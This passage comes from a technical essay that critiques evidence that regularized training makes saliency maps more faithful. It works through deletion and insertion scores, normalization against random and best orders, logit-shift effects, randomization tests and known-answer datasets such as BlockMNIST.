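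However, the setup of the comparison favours the new method. Jiao and colleagues measured stability, insertion and deletion with LIMA, the same search they had used to train their network. Their losses also reward correct predictions from partly black images, which is nearly what the insertion test measures. For GC and CGC, they replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP, a newer gradient-based method suited to transformers. These networks were therefore trained to produce consistent Grad-ECLIP maps, but the table gives the stability of their LIMA maps. The results show that consistency under one saliency method didn't carry over to another, but not whether GC and CGC achieved what they were trained for. Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the GC and CGC networks with an initial learning rate four times as high as the one for their own network, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

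The stability measure has a bias too. It takes the smallest regions that LIMA finds in the original and flipped images and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. If that combined area is more than two thirds of the image, the measure multiplies the result by the fraction of the image left uncovered. This is meant to discourage large regions, but it also lets a network score better just by having smaller ones.

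Two independently chosen regions that each cover a fraction $a$ of the image share about $a^2$ of it and together cover about $2a - a^2$, so their score before any penalty is about $a/(2-a)$. The average region for the ViT-B baseline covers 55% of the image. Two independent regions of that size would score 0.38, which the penalty reduces to 0.08. For the search-based network, one of the paper's figures for the average area is 31%, which gives a score of 0.18 with no penalty. So most of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 could come from the smaller regions. Both networks still do better than chance, by about 0.06 and 0.09, but these are rough estimates because region sizes vary between images.

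Jiao and colleagues also checked whether the maps fell on the labelled objects. For ViT-B, the average share of the LIMA region inside the object's box rose from 0.55 to 0.68. With Grad-ECLIP, the corresponding share rose only from 0.740 to 0.750, and the share of images in which the map located the object fell from 0.866 to 0.864. On ViT-L, both Grad-ECLIP scores improved over the baseline but were slightly below those of CGC. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer is partial.

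Their test of whether LIMA locates the object gives credit for any overlap between the region and the box, so large regions score well. In an experiment that switched off different parts of the search score, the highest result, 0.922, came from a network whose regions covered 81% of the image on average. That network's insertion score was 0.21, less than half the baseline's.

The best evidence for a change in the network's behaviour is its accuracy on transformed images, which doesn't depend on saliency maps. Jiao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt-B, although the ConvNeXt-B did slightly worse on crops and rotations. These gains fit the idea that the networks became less dependent on an object's position and orientation,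 but they are small.

The preprint also seems unfinished. It contains a note requesting missing quantitative support for the ViT-B results under geometric transformations, and the table cited for them contains no such results. It also contains a note to verify and insert the name of a metric. The average region size for the search-based ViT-B is 24.5%, 31.0% or 37.0%, depending on the table, and 37.0% is also the figure for ViT-L. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on their exact size.

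### Consistent maps without consistent reasons

Pillai and Pirsiavash point out that an unreasonable map can have two causes: the saliency method may be wrong, or the network may really be using something it shouldn't. A model with two pixels shows why the difference matters. Let

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$$

A linear model might score a two-pixel image as twice the left pixel plus the right pixel. Its input gradient is (2, 1) for every image. Flipping an image swaps the pixels, so a consistent saliency method would have to give (1, 2) for the flipped image. The gradient is still (2, 1), which is inconsistent but faithful, because the model depends more on the left pixel whatever the image contains.

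We can make the map consistent by training the model or by averaging its maps. For a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the consistency loss is $2(w_1 - w_2)^2$, so training pushes the weights together, perhaps to 1.5 each. The new map, (1.5, 1.5), correctly describes the new model. Averaging the original map with the unflipped map of the flipped image also gives (1.5, 1.5), but this map is wrong because the unchanged model still depends twice as much on the left pixel as on the right.

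*DAVE* (2026) takes a more limited form of the second approach. It is a saliency method for vision transformers that suppresses parts of the map that don't move with the image under small transformations, such as slight rotations. This may remove noise, but it also removes correct information if the network really uses different parts of the image after a rotation.

Maps can also agree when the network relies on different features. In a 7-by-7 map of an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. A network might recognize a bottle by the lettering on its label in the original image and by the label's colour in the flipped image, where the letters are reversed. The map would highlight the label both times. Because a saliency map shows only where the evidence is, a consistency loss can't detect the difference.

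In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) propose a measure that rewards a map for staying the same when the predicted class stays the same, and for changing when the prediction changes. They found that these two goals often conflict. Grad-CAM had the best combined results, but its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes.

This is better than rewarding consistency alone, but a network can still predict the same class from different evidence. If it recognizes a dog by its head in one image and by the grass in the flipped copy, the measure penalizes a saliency method that correctly shows the change. Hiding the head in both images is a more direct check. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the original but only to 0.8 in the flipped copy, the network depends on the head much more in the original, and the maps should differ.

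Whether the network should treat the two images alike depends on the task. Al-afandi and colleagues give the example of a keyboard, whose orientation doesn't matter for recognizing the space bar but can matter for reading the letters on the keys.

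## Does a better deletion score mean a more faithful map?

Much of the evidence that these training methods make saliency maps more faithful comes from deletion scores. A deletion score depends on both the map, which sets the order in which features are deleted, and the network, which produces the predictions. When researchers compare several maps of one network, any difference in score comes from the maps. Regularized training changes the network too, so a better score afterwards may come from the map, the network or both. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that researchers had until then used the deletion test only to compare maps of the same network.

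### Two correct maps with different scores

The four-feature model from earlier has the score $0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d$. Its correct map ranks the features a, b, c, d and has a deletion area of 0.3375. Suppose that regularized training turns this spread-out model into a one-feature model:

$$0.1 + 0.9a$$

A correct map of the one-feature model ranks feature a first. The model's score falls from 1.0 to 0.1 at the first deletion and stays there, so the area is $(1.0/2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1/2)/4 = 0.2125$. Lower is better, so the deletion score has improved by 37%. Both maps rank the features perfectly, so the whole improvement comes from the model.

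The one-feature model still looks better if we subtract the result for random orders as a correction, because random orders average 0.55 on both models. The correct maps beat random orders by 0.3375 on the one-feature model and by 0.2125 on the spread-out model.

The difference disappears if we also divide by the largest improvement over random that any map could achieve on the same model:

$$N = \frac{R - D}{R - B}$$

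Here $D$ is the map's deletion area, $R$ is the average area for random orders and $B$ is the smallest area any order can reach. A score of 0 means the map does no better than chance, and both correct maps score 1, which means no order does better.

Two more models show why both references matter. The all-or-nothing model outputs 1.0 when all four features are present and 0.1 when any is missing. The equal model outputs $0.1 + 0.225(a+b+c+d)$.

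| Model | Correct map, $D$ | Random order, $R$ | Best order, $B$ | $R - D$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out | 0.3375 | 0.55 | 0.3375 | 0.2125 | 1 |
| One-feature | 0.2125 | 0.55 | 0.2125 | 0.3375 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0 | undefined |
| Equal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | undefined |

On the all-or-nothing model, every map gets an excellent area of 0.2125. Even a random map gets this score, which shows that the area is low because the model is fragile. On the equal model, every map gets 0.55 because no feature matters more than another. $N$ is undefined in both cases, as it should be, because a deletion test can't tell good maps from bad ones on these models.

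A wrong map can get a better raw area than a correct map of a different model. If a map of the one-feature model ranks b, a useless feature, first and a second, its area is 0.4375, which is better than the 0.55 of the equal model's correct map. The wrong map's normalized score is only 0.33.

The normalized score still depends only on the order of the features. For the one-feature model, a map that assigns 0.6 to feature a and 0.3 to feature c gets a perfect score of 1, even though the model doesn't use c.

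The best order is also hard to find on real inputs. An image with 784 pixels has too many orders to try. With 16 large regions, as in Jiao and colleagues' experiments, there are about 21 trillion orders but only 65,536 sets of regions that can remain visible. Running the network once on each set is enough to calculate the exact best order, and this is feasible for a sample of images. For single pixels, researchers would need a search that may miss the best order, and they would have to search equally hard on every network. If the search did worse on one network, $R - B$ would be too small for that network and its maps would look too good.

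### When the training loss contains the test

The loss that Ismail and colleagues use for saliency-guided training rewards an output that stays the same when only the high-scored features remain, which is nearly what the sufficiency score measures. On FEVER, training keeps the top 20% of the words, and 20% is also one of the five percentages used in the sufficiency score. The main difference is that training overwrites the other words with copies of high-gradient words, while the test leaves them out.

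The deletion test is less similar to the training loss than the sufficiency test is. Consider a model that outputs 1.0 when either a or b is present and 0.1 when both are missing. If training masks everything except a, the output stays at 1.0 and there is no penalty. But deleting a also leaves the output at 1.0, because b is still present. Perfect sufficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that the output will fall quickly in the deletion test, so the large improvement in deletion scores that Ismail and colleagues found on MNIST is better evidence of faithfulness than their sufficiency scores.

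For text, Ismail and colleagues report only one random control score per dataset, although they compare two differently trained networks. On film reviews, the random sufficiency score was 0.294, far worse than any saliency method's score on either network. Training on masked text may have made the saliency-guided network more tolerant of missing words in general. If so, random words would also score better on that network, but a single random score can't show this. For their artificial time series, they subtracted a separate random score for each network because they recognized that the baseline might differ between models. Doing the same for text would have improved that comparison.

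For Jiao and colleagues, the overlap is nearly complete because they use the LIMA search for both training and evaluation. LIMA's search score includes $p(S)$, $1 - p(X \setminus S)$, and a confidence term. Here $p(S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when only the regions $S$ are visible, and $p(X \setminus S)$ is the probability when $S$ is hidden. Their insertion score is the area under $p(S)$, and their deletion score is the area under $p(X \setminus S)$. LIMA therefore searches directly for an order of regions that does well on both tests.

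The deletion scores before and after training were both close to the best that LIMA could find for each network, so they are estimates of $B$, like the 0.3375 for the spread-out model and the 0.2125 for the one-feature model. The drop in score after training is evidence that the network came to depend on fewer regions, or that good regions became easier for a greedy search to find. It isn't evidence that the new network's maps are more faithful than the old one's, since the normalized score would be near 1 for both.

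But training on part of a test doesn't always improve the result. When Jiao and colleagues kept only $p(S)$ in the search score, insertion was 0.278, well below the untrained baseline's 0.450. When they dropped $p(S)$ and kept the confidence term and $1 - p(X \setminus S)$, it was 0.666, almost as good as the 0.684 with all three terms.

The weight of the extra losses hardly affected the insertion score, which was 0.705 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.706 at a weight of 1. One possible explanation is that a little training on partly black images is enough to raise the score. Fine-tuning another network on images with randomly blackened regions would test this, but the paper has no such experiment.

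### A defence of training on the test

A good defence of this overlap is that the goal was a network that depends on the features its map highlights, so a loss that produces such a network has succeeded. It is accepted practice to train a classifier to reduce its classification errors and then count its errors on new images. Similarly, if a saliency-guided network keeps its prediction on new inputs when only the top 20% of the features remain, what it learned has generalised beyond the training data.

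I think this defence is right as far as it goes.

A better deletion score supports only the conclusion that the highlighted features are enough for the prediction on new inputs, with the replacement values the tester used. The result may differ with another replacement, such as a blur instead of black.

The defence also doesn't show that the network uses the highlighted features when the image is complete. Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water in complete photographs, but masked training has taught it to use the hull whenever black squares appear. If a tester covers the water with black squares, the network switches to the hull and its prediction stays the same, so the water looks irrelevant even though it determined the original prediction. Replacing the water with a meadow from another photograph would be a better check, because it removes the water without adding black squares.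 We don't know how often networks learn to switch like this, but a loss that compares only outputs doesn't prevent it.

### Making masked inputs familiar

Deletion tests have always had the problem that masked inputs are unlike the training data, but the problem is smaller for a network that has trained on masked inputs. That network should keep its predictions for longer as features are removed, whichever features are missing. This improves its insertion and sufficiency scores, where a high probability on partial inputs is good, and worsens its deletion score, where a quick fall in probability is good.

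This bias helps Jiao and colleagues on insertion but probably works against saliency-guided training on deletion, which makes the steeper fall on MNIST somewhat more convincing. Ismail and colleagues argue that a network should train on the kind of mask the tester will use, but they trained with random pixel values and tested with black.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words, to classify texts with and without masks. In each batch, half the texts stay complete. For each of the others, the algorithm picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replaces that share of the tokens, chosen at random, with a mask token. The training uses no saliency maps or human annotations. Afterwards, a deletion test can mask any set of words without giving the model a kind of input it wasn't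 trained on.

Madsen and colleagues checked this in two ways:

1. They masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text as information. A model that handles masks properly should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than that, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it.
2. They compared the model's internal activations on the test texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts, using a statistical test called MaSF. They did this separately for each saliency method, since masking the highest-scored words isn't the same as masking random ones. Only with masked fine-tuning did the masked texts consistently pass.

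The statistical test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. It also flagged a few datasets when every token was masked, although the models performed well in those cases. Madsen and colleagues attribute these flags to the validation data containing few texts that were almost fully masked.

Masked fine-tuning didn't lower performance on complete texts for any of the 16 datasets, according to the paper. It needed up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial reasoning tasks some runs of the larger RoBERTa didn't converge properly.

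To score a map, Madsen and colleagues mask the top words in steps, for example 10% at a time, and recompute the map after each step. Recomputing matters when a text contains the same information twice, because the second copy may become important only after the first has gone. They then measure the area between the map's performance curve and the curve for random masking, and divide it by the area for an ideal map that reduces performance to its fully masked level immediately. These are some of the results, averaged over five training runs, for SST2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2, an artificial reasoning task:

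| Saliency method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 40% | 96% |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12% | 66% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 106% | 136% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 55% | 96% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171% | 136% |
| Beam search | 187% | 139% |

Leave-one-out masks each word separately and records the change in the output. Beam search looks for the masking order that scores best on the deletion test, keeping several promising orders at each step. Signed maps distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Their scores can exceed 100% because removing only the supporting words can push the model further towards the wrong class than removing every word would.

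Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful. In these results, much of the methods' advantage depends on the signs of their scores. With absolute scores on bAbI-2, leave-one-out does no better than input gradients.

The calculation compares each map with an ideal curve that some models can't reach, even with the best deletion order. In the four-feature example, the ideal curve falls to 0.1 at the first deletion and has an area of 0.2125. The one-feature model can reach this, but the spread-out model can't. The spread-out model's correct map would score $0.2125/0.3375$, or 63%, even though no other map could do better. Input gradients score 40% on SST2 and 96% on bAbI-2. They might be less faithful on SST2, the SST2 model might rely on more words, or both. Comparing methods within one column of the table avoids this problem.

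Madsen and colleagues also believe that masked fine-tuning makes saliency maps more faithful, but they don't compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, because their test would be invalid on a model that wasn't trained on masked inputs. They compare their results only with earlier ones from a version of ROAR, where input gradients scored 26% on SST2, compared with 40% under masked fine-tuning. ROAR retrains the model at each step, so the two scores come from different models. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect.

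A fairer experiment would use masked fine-tuning on two models and add saliency guidance to only one. Since both would have trained with masks, any remaining difference would come from the guidance. A model could still rely on different words in complete texts than in masked ones, because Madsen and colleagues compare their training to learning the two kinds of text as separate tasks.

### Changing the map without changing the predictions

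In the examples so far, training changed the model while both maps stayed correct. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the opposite case, where the map changes and the predictions don't. A classifier gives each class a logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i(x)$ to $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any function.

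Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, with logits $2x_1$ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only $x_1$ matters. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes that gradient to (2, 5), so the saliency map ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_2$ still has no effect on the probabilities.

Deletion compares these two maps fairly because the function from inputs to probabilities is fixed. At the input (1, 1), the first class has a probability of 0.88. Deleting $x_1$ lowers it to 0.5, and deleting $x_2$ leaves it at 0.88.

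| Deletion order | Area under the probability | Area under the shifted logit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.60 | 4.25 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.79 | 2.75 |

When the deletion test uses the probability, it correctly gives the better score to the map that puts $x_1$ first. When it uses the shifted logit, it gives the better score to the wrong map, because deleting $x_2$ lowers the logit from 7 to 2. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend running deletion tests with probabilities or accuracy, never with logits.

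*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a large network, a VGG19 altered without changing its output probabilities. The altered network's logit-based heat maps highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows, while heat maps based on the probabilities are unchanged. This alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks that behave identically near an input but have very different logit gradients.

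This matters for regularized training because a penalty on logit gradients can fall without any change in the predictions. If we subtract the largest logit from all of them, the top class's logit is always zero, so its gradient is zero and any penalty on the size of that gradient disappears. Adding a large multiple of one pixel to every logit would make every map extremely sparse. Experiments would have to show whether training produces such shortcuts in practice, but a higher Gini index for logit gradients can't rule them out.

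Bhusal and colleagues compute their maps from gradients of the predicted class's logit. Adversarial training reduces a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control these gradients. The argument that adversarial training works like an L1 penalty applies to the gradients of the loss, so it doesn't by itself explain why the logit gradients became sparser.

Gradients of the loss avoid the shift but can still be distorted. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a tiny, rapid wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10. For very confident predictions, the ordinary loss gradient is close to zero, so even a little noise can dominate the map.

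### Four maps of the same network

Logit gradients often highlight the object, which is surprising if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class. A clean outline of a dog might reflect what the network has learned about how dogs look, and only indirectly how it tells dogs from cats.

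To test this idea, they trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary baseline, which reached 78.0% accuracy. The second had a score-matching penalty, which encourages the implicit model of images to fit the real data, and reached 72.2%. The third had a penalty with the opposite effect and reached 74.9%. The fourth had a penalty on the size of its gradients and reached 76.6%.

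Srinivas and Fleuret first replaced the lowest-scored pixels of each image with the image's average value and measured how well each network kept its accuracy. The networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty did best. They acknowledge that this could be due to better maps or to the networks' greater tolerance for missing pixels.

They then used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove, but measured only the baseline network's accuracy. Every map was therefore tested on the same network, so differences in robustness can't explain the differences in score. The maps from the networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty again did best, and they identified the baseline's unimportant pixels better than the baseline's own gradients did.

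This is the most direct evidence so far that regularization can remove meaningless variation from a map while preserving information about the original network. The opposite result would look like the four-feature example, where the one-feature model's map ranks a first and leaves b, c and d tied. That map is perfect for the one-feature model but incomplete for the original spread-out model, on which breaking the tie at random gives an average area of 0.4125 and a normalized score of 0.65.

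However, all four networks learned from the same photographs, and they probably all rely on the objects. A map that marks the object clearly could score well on any of them while containing little information about that network. Smoother maps may also have an advantage, as Song and colleagues found for ROAR and ROAD. Srinivas and Fleuret could have checked both possibilities by also testing a blurred version of the baseline's map and a map from a second ordinary network.

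### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison between an ordinary network and a regularized one should include a random removal order and a best removal order for each network. It should also use a feature-removal method and an attribution method, neither of which was used in training.

The networks should have similar accuracy too, because a less accurate or less confident network starts lower on the deletion curve. If all three weights of the spread-out model shrink by a fifth, its score for the complete input is 0.82 instead of 1.0. The order of the features stays the same, but the area under the curve falls from 0.3375 to 0.29. Bhusal and colleagues partly address this by testing only images that all three of their networks classify correctly, but the networks may still differ in confidence on those images.

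Finally, researchers should train each network several times, since different random starts can lead to different features and different scores.

The table shows which of these controls six papers used in their main deletion tests. For saliency-guided training and Karkehabadi and colleagues' SaliencyDecor, the main test is the one on MNIST. For score matching, it is the test of all four maps on the baseline.

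| Training method | Random order | Best order | New removal method | New attribution method | Similar accuracy | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-guided training | plotted, not subtracted | no | yes | partly | yes | five runs |
| SaliencyDecor | no | no | not stated | apparently not | yes | none reported |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | none in main text | none in main text | yes | yes | no | none in main text |
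| Search-based consistency | no | approximate | no | no | yes | none reported |
| Masked fine-tuning | yes | idealized | no, by design | yes | same network | five runs |
| Score matching | none reported | no | yes | no | same network | none reported |

"Partly" means Ismail and colleagues tested several attribution methods besides the input gradients they trained with, but all of them also use gradients. "Same network" means the test compares maps on one network, so accuracy is the same for every map.

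Among the comparisons between differently trained networks, the MNIST test of saliency-guided training has the most controls. Its main gap is that it doesn't measure the score for the best deletion order, so the improvement could come from a network that relies on fewer pixels. Adding each network's area for a random order would take very little computation, because a random order requires no gradients. Searching for the best order would take more, but a few hundred test images would probably be enough to show whether the normalized score had improved.

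## What do randomization tests and tasks with known answers show?

A regularized network learns from both the task and the penalty, and either could make its saliency maps clean. A map might have one neat highlight because the network learned to recognize dogs by their heads, but the penalty might also produce a few neat highlights in every map, whatever the network learned. Randomization tests can help separate these explanations by destroying what the network learned and checking whether its maps change.

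Randomizing the weights isn't enough to separate the effect of the penalty from what the network has learned about the task. It erases both, so the maps should change whichever one they reflect. The test is more useful for finding effects of the architecture. For example, Bhusal and colleagues' smoothing block contains a fixed blur, which would remain even if every trained weight were random.

### Training on shuffled labels

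A more telling control trains four networks, with and without the regularizer on both true and shuffled labels. Shuffling removes the real relationship between images and classes, so the network can't learn it. Suppose the regularizer raises the Gini index of the maps from 0.5 to 0.7 when the labels are true. If it also raises the index to 0.7 when they are shuffled, that counts against the method, because the sparsity comes from the regularizer and is no evidence that the network learned anything about the classes.

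I think this result is quite likely, because several of these penalties don't depend on the correct label. The KL term in saliency-guided training compares two outputs of the same network, and CGC compares maps for whichever class the network predicts. An optimizer can therefore reduce either penalty even when the labels are shuffled.

Equal sparsity wouldn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, though. A network that has memorized shuffled labels still bases its predictions on some pixels, perhaps an odd mark in each photograph, and a sparse map could correctly show them. It would be more worrying if the maps for both regularized networks highlighted the same outline of the dog. A deletion test on the memorized images could check whether the second network used that outline.

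Gong and colleagues came closest to running this control, but their adversarially trained network couldn't memorize the shuffled labels, and its maps were zero everywhere. Training on a few hundred images or weakening the penalty might solve this. Ismail, Xu, Pillai, Jiao and their respective colleagues don't appear to have tried the control on their own methods.

Without a randomization test, measures of cleanliness are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues measured the compressed file size of their maps and the maps' entropy, which is lower for simpler maps. On ImageNet, SCAAT reduced the average compressed size of a gradient map from 13.2 to 7.1 kilobytes, but it might have shrunk the files just as much if the model had been trained on shuffled labels.

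Reporting the Gini index of pure noise for comparison would also help. A map whose scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero has a Gini index of about 0.41. Maps from the ordinary network that Bhusal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.49, which isn't much higher.

### A visual check with random weights

Jiao and colleagues tested their search-based method by progressively randomizing the weights of a ViT-B/16. Its Grad-ECLIP maps changed visibly. They conclude that the maps depend on what the network learned, not only on the structure of the image.

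The only evidence is example heat maps from one network, with no similarity scores. The paper describes no comparison with an ordinary ViT-B/16, whose Grad-ECLIP maps might change in the same way, so the result may reflect Grad-ECLIP more than the training. The test also leaves out LIMA, the saliency method used in training. LIMA would probably pass easily, because it chooses regions by their effect on the network's output, and random weights change that output completely.

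Pillai and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for CGC partly because it had passed the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. But those tests used networks that had not been trained to produce particular Grad-CAM maps. CGC includes the maps in the training loss, so the optimizer can shape them directly, and the earlier result may not carry over. Checking this would require repeating the tests on a network trained with CGC.

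### Sparse maps can look similar without overlapping

Anyone who runs these tests on regularized networks also needs a suitable measure of similarity. Suppose two maps have 100 pixels each, and each map highlights five pixels with a score of 1 and gives the rest 0. If the maps have no highlighted pixels in common, they still agree on 90 of the 100 pixels.

Two random maps agree on about 50% of all pixels if each highlights half of them, and on about 90% if each highlights only 5%. A regularizer that makes maps sparser therefore raises this agreement even between unrelated maps.

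SSIM, which compares maps patch by patch, can have the same problem. Suppose the 100 pixels are divided into 25 patches of four, and each map's five highlighted pixels fall in two patches that are blank in the other map. The remaining 21 patches are blank in both maps and count as identical, so the average similarity is about 0.84 even though the maps share no highlighted pixels. In a randomization test, a map could therefore look unchanged when all its highlights had moved.

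Rank correlation can fail in the opposite direction, making a map seem to have changed completely when its highlights stayed in place. Most of the ranking consists of tiny scores whose order hardly matters. If two 100-pixel maps rank the same five pixels highest, in the same order, but rank the other 95 at random, their rank correlation averages only 0.14.

It is safer to count the top-scored pixels the two maps share and compare that count with chance. Two random sets of five pixels out of 100 share 0.25 pixels on average.

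### Time series with known answers

Even a well-measured randomization test shows only that a saliency map depends on training. Researchers can test whether the map highlights the right features by building a dataset in which they know where the information is.

Ismail and colleagues tested saliency-guided training on ten artificial time series datasets. Each example has 50 features measured at 50 time steps, so it contains 2,500 values. In most datasets, the researchers marked the class by adding 1 to every value in a rectangular block for the positive class and subtracting 1 for the negative class. The block covers 900 values in some datasets and as few as 225 in others, and in some its position varies between examples. Each dataset has 1,000 training examples and 100 test examples.

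They trained four kinds of network with and without saliency guidance: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention mechanism that gives it direct access to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. All of them reached 99% or 100% accuracy, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences between the maps.

To evaluate a map, they selected increasing shares of the highest-scored values. Precision is the share of selected values that are informative, and recall is the share of informative values that were selected. They computed weighted versions of both, took the areas under the resulting curves and subtracted the areas for a random ranking on the same network. A negative number means the map did worse than chance. The table shows the averages over the ten datasets for integrated gradients.

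| Network | Precision, ordinary | Precision, saliency-guided | Recall, ordinary | Recall, saliency-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| TCN | 0.233 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.176 |

The TCN with saliency guidance had the best precision and recall in the table. Its precision improved on eight of the ten datasets and fell on the other two. The largest gain, from 0.246 to 0.451, was on a dataset with only six informative features. On one of the two where it fell, precision dropped from 0.180 to 0.114.

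For transformers, saliency guidance lowered average precision with five of the six saliency methods that Ismail and colleagues tried. It also lowered average recall with four of the six, although they write in their supplement that it improved recall.

The share of values masked in training may explain some of the uneven results, because it doesn't match the share that is uninformative. In two of the datasets, the informative block covers 900 of the 2,500 values, or 36%. For the transformer, Ismail and colleagues masked 30% of the values on one of these datasets and 90% on the other. Masking 90% leaves 250 values, so it must hide at least 650 of the 900 informative ones, and the network learns to do without them. If they chose these shares using precision and recall, they also used the known answers to tune the method, and the improvements would probably be smaller on real data.

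### Do LSTM maps still favour late time steps?

Some of the same researchers had previously found that an LSTM's saliency maps mostly highlight late time steps, even when the information comes earlier. To test whether saliency guidance helps, Ismail and colleagues made three more datasets, with the informative values early, in the middle or late in the series. For an ordinary LSTM, precision and recall rose as the informative values moved later. They found no such bias with saliency guidance.

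This is good evidence because the correct answer is known. If all the information about the class is in the early steps, an accurate LSTM must have used them, so a map that highlights mainly the late steps is wrong.

The improvement isn't equally clear on the ten main datasets. On the Middle dataset, saliency guidance raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.261 below chance to 0.036 below, but the precision of input gradients was 0.280 below chance with or without it. Saliency guidance seems to improve the LSTM's maps with some saliency methods and leave them poor with others.

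### Do high gradients mark useful pixels?

Photographs don't come with known answers, but retraining can show which pixels help to predict the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, introduced the DiffROAR test that Gong and colleagues later used. Here, one copy of the dataset keeps only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, the other keeps only the $k$% with the smallest, and the score is the difference in test accuracy after retraining:

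$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the low-gradient pixels were more useful.

Ordinary ResNets got negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels. Adversarially trained networks got clearly positive scores on all four datasets. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures. When the copies kept 20% of the pixels, three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarially trained ones scored about 15.

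In these experiments, stronger attacks during training gave higher scores, but Gong and colleagues found that the gain in DiffROAR shrank again when attacks became strong. The results may be compatible, because one of Shah and colleagues' attack limits was 6/255, or about 0.024, and Gong and colleagues saw the decline between 0.01 and 0.05. This assumes that both groups measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

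Networks trained against Euclidean attacks also got positive scores, although Lunk and colleagues had found that this training doesn't make gradients sparser. The two groups used different networks and attacks, but together their results suggest that a gradient map can rank pixels better without becoming sparser.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR relies on retrained networks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes these networks learn the same features as the original. They also give an example in which the test can't work. If every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, all pixels are equally informative, so no ranking can be better than another.

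### A digit in one of two places

They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset with a known answer. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or bottom.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. The ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

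Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary maps also highlight places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the ordinary maps then highlighted only the digit.

A simple model shows how leakage can happen. Suppose each input has five numbers. One is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other four are 0. The position of the nonzero number varies from one input to the next. A model that adds up all five numbers always predicts the class correctly, but its gradient is 1 at every position, including the four that contain 0.

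Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. On a dataset like this one, some classifier with the largest possible margin has equally large gradients at every position where the signal can appear, and zero gradients where it never does. An ordinary network showed the same pattern in an experiment with five positions that could hold the signal and five that were always empty. A network trained against attacks that changed each input number by up to 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal.

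The five-number model also suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can lower the sum by 1.75, enough to turn +1 into a negative number. A model that ignores any number between −0.35 and 0.35 is safer, because the attacker can then only weaken the signal from 1 to 0.65. This second model's gradient is zero at the empty positions, so its map highlights only the signal.

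The ordinary map correctly reflects the network's sensitivity to the patterned block, since drawing a digit there would probably change the output. But someone who reads the map as showing what determined this prediction would wrongly conclude that the pattern mattered. Adversarial training changes the network so that this reading is more accurate.

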